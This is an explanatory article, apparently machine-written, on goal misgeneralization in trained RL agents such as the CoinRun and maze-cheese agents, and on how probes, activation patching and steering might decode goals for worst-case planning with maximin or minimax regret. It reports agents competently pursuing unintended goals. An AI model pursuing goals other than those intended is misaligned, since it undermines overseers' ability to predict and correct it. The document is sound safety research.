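# Goals decoded from policy networks as a basis for worst-case reasoning

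## Goals inside a trained policy, and what worst-case reasoning would need from them

A policy network is a neural network that maps an agent's observations to probabilities over its next actions. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen and the actions are button presses. A language model is also a policy network, since it takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably.

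In recent years researchers have looked inside the policy networks of some agents that walk mazes, push boxes around a puzzle or play chess, and have found information about where the agent is heading or what it will do next. Sometimes they could change where the agent went by editing that information. A decoded goal is an estimate of what the agent is trying to reach, read from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) or its weights (the numbers set during training). Every decoded goal is somewhat uncertain. One way to handle this uncertainty is to define a goal set, which contains every goal the evidence leaves possible, and prepare for the worst of them. Whether anyone could define such a set with confidence depends first on how these networks come to have anything like a goal.

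### What reward leaves behind

Reinforcement learning builds a policy by trial and error. The network starts with random weights, so at first it acts more or less at random. After each action, the environment returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. PPO, a widely used algorithm described in *Vejde* (2025), does this with an "actor" that produces the action probabilities and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The update raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

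Reward affects the network only through that update. The finished network need not receive reward as input, and nothing in the procedure requires it to store a description of what earned reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a robot rewarded for picking up trash, where the reward strengthens whatever routines recognize trash, seek it and put it away. Turner also predicted that agents trained this way will not come to value reward itself above all. Even if that prediction fails for some systems, knowing the reward function is not enough to determine what the network ended up pursuing, or whether it pursues anything.

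### The CoinRun agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstration that a trained agent can pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

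This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. It differs from ordinary failure, in which an agent acts incompetently in an unfamiliar situation, and from a badly written reward, since the reward here was correct. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was presumably easier to learn.

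Fairly little variety in training is enough to fix this fault. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn, without reward, in levels like those used for testing. CoinRun is therefore a solved toy problem, but it is still instructive because the people who fixed it already knew which two goals to separate.

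Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training will accept this policy, though the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find it.

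The goals "go to the end wall" and "go right" explain most of the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested which fit better by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, still moving right. The critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor and critic from a single training run therefore differed from each other, and neither matched the reward.

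Even "go right" may be a simplification. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see coins would have, which could mean it was weakly drawn to them. But *CoinRun* suggests that a similar surplus of 3.63% arose because a trained agent avoids monsters, lava and dead ends, and so has more chances to bump into a coin.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formula that comes close to defining a goal set. Start with a prior probability η(R) for each possible reward function R, observe a trajectory τ, and update:

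η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would have produced that trajectory. Keeping every R whose updated probability is above some cut-off would give a set of possible goals. They also computed the probability that a trajectory came from a goal-directed agent rather than a "device" that follows a fixed policy. In a small grid world, where each possible goal was one square, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent heading for the wrong square and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and then got lost. They say the method does not scale, because a sensible prior over goals is hard to define and the sums soon become intractable. A more fundamental problem is that behaviour cannot distinguish between two goals that explain it equally well, which is the reason for looking inside the policy network.

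### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen label from a network's activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at some layer, W and b are fitted numbers, and g turns the result into a prediction. For the CoinRun agent, one could record activations over thousands of frames and label each frame with the coin's position, then fit the probe on some frames and test it on the rest. If it predicts the position accurately on the test frames, the activations contain information about where the coin is.

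A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the information the probe decodes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely correlates with the label, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A flexible enough probe can also compute the answer itself. One partial safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Failure is ambiguous too, since the information may be there in a form the probe cannot read. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that a probe can find only what somebody thought to label, which matters a good deal for goal sets. For example, probes for the coin and for the wall would never have found the goal "go right".

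Showing that a network uses the information a probe reads from it requires intervening on its activations. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts, researchers used probes to recover the state of the board from the network's activations, then edited those activations and saw the predicted moves shift to suit the edited board. Probing and intervention do not always agree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which a probe read spatial information well. Editing a single direction in the activations had a clear spatial effect in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, the same kind of edit had no effect distinguishable from chance, and removing a larger block of dimensions had no selective effect either.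 Elazar and colleagues had concluded in 2021 that a probe's accuracy does not track how much the property matters to the task, a point *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) restates.

Activation patching is the most common intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activations at one chosen place in the network with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the activations there carry information about the landmark that the network uses. For a game-playing agent, the natural pair is two levels that differ only in where the coin lies.

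Patching activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary to keep it. If two components each carry the agent's target and either would do, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases in which a backup component makes up for about 70% of the loss when researchers disable the main one. They also stress that a result covers only the inputs tried, which limits its use when the concern is situations unlike any tried before.

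*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time can also miss interactions between components. Suppose component A, with output a, feeds component B, whose output is normally b = ma + c, and let a₀ be A's unpatched value. Suppose too that the network's output contains a term proportional to (a − a₀)(b − ma − c). If we patch only A, B recomputes and the second factor is zero, and if we patch only B, A stays at a₀ and the first factor is zero. No single patch can reveal the term, though it may matter whenever both components change together. In the three trained language models the paper examines, single patches never missed such interactions completely, but they usually gave much weaker evidence of them than patching both components did. In the one well-studied circuit it tests directly, altering the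 upstream component changed the downstream one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring, but the paper treats the result as exploratory.

Steering changes behaviour by editing activations or weights without ordinary retraining. A common method takes the average activations over examples of a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of an unwanted one, and adds the resulting vector v to the activations h while the network runs, giving h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues count a consistent effect as evidence that the edited representation influences behaviour, but warn that a direction found in one setting may fail in another, or may work through a pathway the network does not normally use. If an agent walks to the coin after someone adds a "coin" vector, this shows that the agent can be steered there, but not where it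 was heading before.

These interventions rarely explain a behaviour completely. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a group of components that together produce some behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. An agent's unexplained behaviour is the part of its action choice that no goal in the set predicts. A worst-case forecast that leaves this part out describes an agent whose actions follow those goals more closely than the real agent's do.

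### A set of two goals

Suppose the evidence has narrowed the CoinRun agent's goal to two candidates, reaching the coin and moving right. Someone wants to run the agent in a level where the coin is halfway along and a fragile object is at the far right. If the goal is the coin, the agent stops halfway and does no harm. If the goal is moving right, it breaks the fragile object. A person who thought the coin 95% likely to be the goal might run it anyway, but worst-case reasoning means planning for the breakage. This requires no probabilities for the two candidates, only that the agent's goal be one of them.

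That condition is easy to get wrong. Someone who had relied on the critic would have listed the coin and the wall as goals. If the fragile object were just behind a permeable wall, both goals would imply that it survives, but the actual agent went through the wall every time. A goal set's coverage is the probability that it contains the goal the agent is pursuing. The central question is how high a coverage the evidence from inside a network can justify.

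What else worst-case reasoning requires depends on how the set of candidate goals is used. The simplest use is to forecast what a competent agent would do in pursuit of each goal and report the worst result. Sharkey and colleagues expect that understanding an AI system's goals, or more cautiously the mechanisms that determine its plans and actions, should help to predict its behaviour across many contexts. If 𝒢 is the set, g\* the agent's goal and L(g) the harm done by an agent pursuing g, then the harm is at most the largest L(g) in 𝒢 when two equally substantial conditions hold: g\* is in 𝒢, and the agent behaves as predicted from g\*.

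Someone steering an agent can also use a set of candidate goals to look for an edit that makes the agent acceptable whichever of those goals it started with. The set has to include the agent's actual goal, and the edit has to work in every case, even if the agent's behaviour depends on a component that nobody patched.

The set of goals can instead go to a separate, cautious planner, human or machine, which treats the agent as part of the environment and decides where to put the barriers. The planner might use maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best, or minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best option. It doesn't need a working edit to the network, but it does need to know how an agent with each goal would respond to barriers.

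### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth's 2022 essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes replacing the goals inside a network, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI develops an internal concept of something we would be content for it to aim at, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the AI develops a general-purpose internal search process that can look for ways of achieving whatever target it receives. If both assumptions hold, researchers could find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the target of the search.

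If this worked, a trained system would no longer pursue some goal of its own in place of the one its designers trained it for, but they would still have to choose the target. Wentworth did not think the scheme robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He expected that developers would have to retarget repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system could get going. A later essay, *the pointer resolution problem*, argues that the network may well contain a concept corresponding to what we care about, but that this concept may still be very fuzzy.

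The more damaging objection concerns the search. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of the work of finding a good plan is then in generating those candidates. Efficient search methods rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb about which options to consider, and Shah expected these to be specific to the goal. If only the goal changes, the heuristics will keep proposing plans suited to the old one. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal were changed to maximizing the number of pawns it ever has, its finely tuned heuristics for finding winning moves would not help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

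Wentworth replied that many heuristics belong to the environment and serve any goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance ignores the walls but is still a rough guide to how far away any destination is. Wentworth added that people take on new tasks all the time, so something in them must be retargetable. Shah eventually granted that a network might be built with a general search that calls itself on smaller problems, in which case one would retarget only the outermost call, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on. The disagreement is empirical, and the answer may differ from one network to the next. If Shah is right about a given network, its goal may not be stored in any single place. It would be spread over the habits that generate options and the habits that judge them, and editing one of these would leave the rest directed at the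 old goal.

Worst-case reasoning can still work in that case, because a forecaster or a separate planner doesn't need a slot to write a goal to. One participant in the same discussion accepted the Stockfish argument but still thought that detecting a system's goal would be valuable even with no way to change it. The forecaster or planner doesn't need the exact goal either, since a fuzzy concept can go into the set as several sharper versions. Any unnecessary members only make the planner guard against something that was never going to happen.

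Omitting the agent's actual goal from the set is a different kind of error, because the limit then doesn't apply to that agent. Listing every conceivable goal would ensure coverage, but almost any action would be disastrous under some goal on the list, so the planner could do nothing. A useful set therefore has to leave goals out, and the tools are weakest at ruling goals out. A successful probe or patch can add a candidate, but a failed one is poor evidence for removing it, because a probe may miss information encoded in another form and a backup component may compensate for a patch. The agent may also resemble the route-memorizer in the grid world, which scored 0.07 for goal-directedness and had no goal for any list to include.

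## Worst-case choice when the possible goals are listed

Suppose somebody has already decided which goals to leave out, and a planner has the rest as a list. The planner also has a number for how well each available option would serve each goal, and must choose without knowing which goal is the right one. With two goals and three options, the payoffs might be these:

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
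| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

A planner using maximin picks C, because its worst payoff is 3, compared with 1 for A and 2 for B. A planner using minimax regret calculates how far each option falls short of the best payoff available under each goal, which is 10 under goal 1 and 6 under goal 2. The largest shortfall is 5 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, so this planner picks A.

The usual reason for preferring regret is that planning for the worst payoff often produces overly cautious policies (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020, *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*). C fits that description, since it isn't the best option under either goal. But minimax regret can be cautious too. Suppose there is a third goal, under which the payoffs are −20 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C. A's largest shortfall rises from 5 to 26, while B's and C's stay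 at 8 and 7, so C is now the minimax-regret choice as well. A planner who had wrongly left goal 3 off the list would have chosen A, expecting to fall short by 5 at most.

Under minimax regret, removing a rejected option can also change the planner's choice, an awkward feature that maximin lacks. If option A, which neither rule picks, becomes unavailable while the three goals stay the same, the best payoff under goal 1 drops from 10 to 3. B's largest shortfall becomes 1 and C's becomes 3, so the planner switches from C to B.

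All of this assumes the planner must settle on one option. In the original table, choosing A with probability 4/13 and B otherwise gives an average payoff of about 4.5 under either goal, which beats C's guaranteed 3. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a simpler case with two actions, each of which pays 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0, but choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of one half. The guarantee covers only the average, so someone who acts once may still get the lower payoff.

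### Rewards known only within limits

An agent in a maze makes a long series of choices, so its options are whole policies. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) replace the single reward function with the set ℛ of all reward functions r that satisfy Cr ≤ d. Each row sets one linear limit, such as "the coin is worth at most 5" or "the coin is worth at least as much as the wall". The limits can come from an expert, a user's answers to questions or observed behaviour.

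They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s,a), which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then r·f, the sum of r(s,a)f(s,a) over all states and actions. Minimax regret takes three steps, where g stands for any rival policy:

Regret(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f)

MaxRegret(f) = max over r in ℛ of Regret(f, r)

MMR(ℛ) = min over f of MaxRegret(f)

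If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ on average, whichever reward in ℛ is correct. The maximin choice would instead be the f with the largest minimum of r·f over ℛ.

Regan and Boutilier treat the calculation as a game. The planner proposes a policy, and an imaginary adversary picks the reward function and rival policy that maximize the proposal's regret, which is how far it falls short of the rival. The planner adds this pair to a list and finds the best policy against everything on the list. They repeat this until the adversary can't find a pair that gives a larger regret than those already listed. The adversary must keep the same reward function for a whole episode. If it could change the function at every step, to represent a goal that switches during the episode, the calculated regret could be much larger.

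When the maximum regret is still too high, the planner can shrink ℛ by asking the user questions of the form "Is r(s,a) at least b?" If b is the midpoint of the reward's current range, either answer halves that range. One strategy always asks about the reward with the widest range. A better one gives priority to rewards that matter to the current policy or to the adversary's rival policy. Regan and Boutilier tested the strategies on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. The better strategy brought maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, although the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. In a task about sharing computing resources between servers, it asked about only 12% of the rewards.

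This means a planner can leave much of a goal unknown and still choose well, which is encouraging for decoded goals. But Regan and Boutilier had someone to answer the questions. With a trained network, the answers would have to come from experiments, and a probe that locates the coin in the network's activations does not show whether reaching the coin is worth at least 5.

A planner trying to serve the listed goals does not need to list weighted averages of them separately, because a policy's regret under a weighted average of two reward functions is never more than the larger of its regrets under the two. Someone forecasting another agent's behavior may need to list them, because an agent with mixed goals can act differently from an agent with either goal alone. Suppose the left end of a corridor scores 1 on goal 1 and 0 on goal 2, the right end scores the reverse, and the middle scores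 0.6 on both. An agent with only one of the goals goes to one end. An agent that weights them equally scores 0.5 at each end and 0.6 in the middle, so it goes to the middle. If a fragile object stands there, a forecast based only on the two listed goals will miss the damage.

### How hard the calculation is

The calculation is fairly easy for a short list of goals in a known environment. Grand-Clément shows that if the planner may randomize, maximin over a finite list of reward functions is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The planner maximizes t subject to t ≤ rᵢ·f for every reward rᵢ on the list. Minimax regret has nearly the same form. The planner finds the best achievable value Vᵢ for each goal separately, then minimizes δ subject to Vᵢ − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every goal.

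A set defined by linear constraints can be much harder because it may have an enormous number of corners to check. Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that finding the minimax-regret policy is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. They reduce the work by considering only policies that are optimal for some reward in the set.

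The problem is also hard when the candidates differ in how the environment behaves. They differ in this way for a planner who treats the agent as part of the environment, because the agent's response to a barrier depends on its goal. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study finite lists of MDPs that may differ in both rewards and transition probabilities. They prove that finding the best single policy is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

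The exact algorithm, KAPS, found the best single policy and proved it optimal for 9 of 13 test problems within five minutes on a laptop, while an older exact method did so for 3. The number of states predicted difficulty poorly. KAPS solved a 501-state maintenance problem with 18 candidate models in 9 seconds, but on a 64-state grid with 5 candidates it ran out of time with a gap of about 20% between the best regret found and the proven lower limit.

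Lutz and colleagues also let the planner prepare several policies and choose among them once the true model is known. Adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, and in two of the benchmarks it eliminated regret. For decoded goals, however, just before the agent ran, someone would have to establish which goal was correct. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a less demanding method, in which a mechanism selects among the prepared policies as evidence accumulates during the run.

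### Sets drawn from probabilities

Instead of setting limits on the reward, one can assign probabilities to reward functions and build the set from those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer writes a reward function that works well on maps containing only those kinds of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never considered. If it follows the written reward literally, it may drive through the lava.

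Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A path's reward is w·φ, where φ counts features of the path, such as steps on each terrain, and w gives each feature a weight. If φ̃ is the average count for a robot following the written reward in the training environment, the probability of a candidate w is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

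Here β measures confidence in the designer, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that give every path a high reward. The training maps had no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the evidence does not change the probabilities of the lava weights. Some weights that make lava very bad therefore remain likely.

The robot draws a sample of weights from this distribution and picks the path whose worst reward over the sample is highest. On test maps with 5% lava, the robot entered the lava far less often with this method. The method still helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw numerical observations, but it worked less well when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. One drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

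The sample has to include the dangerous possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared taking the worst weights for a whole path with taking them separately at every step, and found the step-by-step version considerably more reliable. They suspect this is because the whole-path version needs a single sampled w that captures the worst case for every terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain one.

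*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that builds its set of hypotheses about the world without sampling. Each hypothesis predicts both observations and rewards. The agent ranks the hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then applies maximin to the hypotheses it kept, and sometimes lets a trusted mentor decide.

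Cohen and Hutter prove a safety result for this agent about events that have never happened. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses matches the true world until such an event, E, occurs, and predicts zero reward forever after. Observations made before E cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the truth, so it probably stays in the set if β is high enough, and maximin then steers the agent away from E. The probability that E first happens because of an action chosen by the agent rather than the mentor is at most (1 − β)/p, where p is the hypothesis's initial probability.

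That bound can require a very large set. If p is one in a million, a bound of 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. With β at 0.95, the bound is useless unless p exceeds 5%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose the actions for a period before the agent takes over could raise the relevant probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses, and the full calculation is intractable. Still, the theorem shows how a set that holds 95% of the probability can leave out the hypothesis that would have prevented a disaster.

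### The missing payoff scale

Multiplying every payoff under goal 2 in the original table by ten changes the choice under both rules. A now has a payoff of 10 under either goal, B has 2 under goal 1 and 60 under goal 2, and C has 3 under goal 1 and 30 under goal 2. Maximin now selects A instead of C. The largest shortfalls are 50 for A, 8 for B and 30 for C, so minimax regret now selects B instead of A. An agent pursuing goal 2 would still behave exactly as before because, as Grand-Clément notes, multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policies are optimal for it.

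However, adding a constant can change the choice of a planner with more than one goal. If every original payoff under goal 2 rises by 10, maximin switches from C to A, while minimax regret still picks A because the shortfalls stay the same. Minimax regret therefore needs a common unit for the goals, and maximin needs a common zero as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had this problem with their robot, because an arbitrary choice of zero could determine which action looked safest. They tried several reference points, and the average feature count from training worked best in their tests.

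More data would not necessarily determine the scale. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. Neither optimal behaviour nor a complete set of preferences between gambles determines its scale. Noisy choices can reveal more, because an agent that makes random errors will make more of them when the options are close in value. But this works only if one knows precisely how errors depend on reward, and nobody has established this for the networks from which researchers have decoded goals.

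A decoded location has no payoff scale. A probe might show that a network represents a square in the top-right corner, and an intervention might show that the agent heads there because of that representation. Neither result gives the value of reaching the square relative to reaching the coin or reaching nothing. The length of a steering direction is measured in units of activation, so doubling it may change the agent's behaviour more without making the goal twice as valuable.

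Someone therefore has to choose the scale. A common convention rescales each goal so that its worst available payoff is 0 and its best is 1. In the original table, this changes C's payoffs to 0.125 and 0.4, and both rules then pick C. The convention is not neutral, because it treats the two goals as equally important, which reverses the choice under minimax regret.

When the planner wants to guard against an agent, a better solution is to measure every outcome by the planner's own losses. This gives all the candidate goals a common unit and a common zero. In the CoinRun example, the fragile object costs the same to replace whether the agent was looking for a coin or just moving right. The planner still has to predict what the agent would do under each goal and decide how bad each result would be.

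### The worst case over training levels

When there is only one goal to serve, there is no need to compare goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues know the intended goal and take the worst case over training levels. An adversary searches for levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the policy trains on those levels. If the policy heads for a corner instead of the cheese, the adversary can choose levels where the cheese is outside that corner.

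They prove that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same collection. When the policy can see the whole level, it can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture. Maximin over levels gives no such guarantee, because the adversary can choose levels where no policy can earn much.

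The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse could learn the wrong goal. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In another, it usually shared a square with a dish. The third, Keys and Chests, rewarded opening chests, but a mouse could learn to collect more keys than it needed. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal in the corner and chest worlds until the right and wrong goals led to different behavior in about 10% of levels. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent the wrong goal.

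Regret-based training usually needed fewer of these levels. In the corner world, every version tested learned the intended goal when these levels made up 1% of the total. The most effective version, ACCEL, keeps a store of high-regret levels and makes small random edits to them. When the researchers gave it the exact value of the best possible reward for each level, it was highly robust in all three worlds even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals.

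In practice the best possible reward is usually unknown. An estimate that takes less computation is the highest reward the agent has obtained on that level. This estimate worked badly in Keys and Chests, where the agent rarely got a high reward by chance in the levels that mattered, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

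Minimax-regret training does not examine the network's activations or produce a list of candidate goals. It also requires a correct reward signal in the unusual levels that distinguish the goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a designer's reward function may be wrong in those levels. Someone who receives a finished network and cannot retrain it would still have to determine its goal.

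## The maze agent that seeks cheese or a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to determine a trained network's goal without retraining it. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to steer a mouse through mazes and find a piece of cheese. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already described many of the results in a blog post with the same title.

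The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It receives the entire maze as a 64 × 64 colour picture and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to do nothing. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The agent started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

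### Which way the agent turns

The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in about 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right about that often.

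To do better, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. It used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to get the cheese as each distance increased. The regression correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, making a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese".

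The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others leaves it above 81%. In one maze from the earlier blog post, the agent makes a four-square detour for the cheese. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it doesn't make a two-square detour.

An agent that gave each destination a fixed value would not behave like this. With a discount factor γ, it would choose the cheese when

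V(cheese) · γ^d(cheese) > V(corner) · γ^d(corner)

where V is the value of a destination and d is the number of steps to it. Straight-line distances do not appear in this formula. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

The researchers also think the agent is more likely to seek the cheese when the cheese is visually close, even after accounting for the number of steps to it. The evidence for this is weaker than for step distance, which they tested directly. When they lengthened the route to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to go for it. They are more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square. In the discussion under the earlier blog post, they reported that it failed to predict the outcome in some regressions on a second batch of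 10,000 mazes.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels with 32,768 activations in all. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 whose positive activations moved with it.

The researchers tested whether the agent uses these 11 channels with a form of activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

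The second figure would be zero if the channels encoded only the position of the cheese, so they must also encode a little other information that affects the agent's choices. The 40% is harder to interpret because even a perfect transplant would change fewer than 100% of decisions, since the first move toward the cheese is often the same when the cheese is in a new place.

Another measurement gave less impressive results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes, and compared the 11 cheese channels with 11 others chosen at random:

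| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position matters only for the cheese channels. But most of these channels' effect remains when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues suspect that they happened to pick channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's actions. They also point out that averaging over every square can hide large changes at a few important ones.

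The channels are clearly related to the cheese, but it's less clear that they amount to a goal. A commenter on the earlier blog post asked why the researchers treated channel 55, one of the 11, as part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a target, and that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would count as changing its motivation.

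That answer may be enough for steering the agent, but it doesn't help much with building a goal set. When Mini and colleagues transplanted activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the implied position, just as it often ignores real cheese that far away. Reading channel 55 would therefore show where the cheese is, which is already visible in the maze, but not whether the agent is going there. Mini and colleagues identified no corresponding channels for the corner, so the evidence for a corner goal comes from the agent's behaviour and a steering experiment.

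### Moving the target with a single activation

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed only one of the 32,768 activations. They chose a location in the maze and set the channel 55 activation at the corresponding grid position to +5.5. The agent often went to that location and ignored the real cheese.

The farther a target was from the route between the start and the top-right corner, the harder it was to send the agent there. In the discussion under the earlier blog post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the agent to the top left of the maze around 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

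Mini and colleagues measured the effect more systematically with what they call the normalized path probability. For a shortest route of t steps, with π(aᵢ | sᵢ) the probability of the correct action at step i, this is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

They removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and averaged the results. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

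These figures are averages per step, not the chance of reaching the target. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow a ten-step route without deviating 2.6% of the time. At 0.647, this drops to 1.3%. The agent could still arrive after pausing or taking a wrong turn, but it is hard to tell from these averages how often it does.

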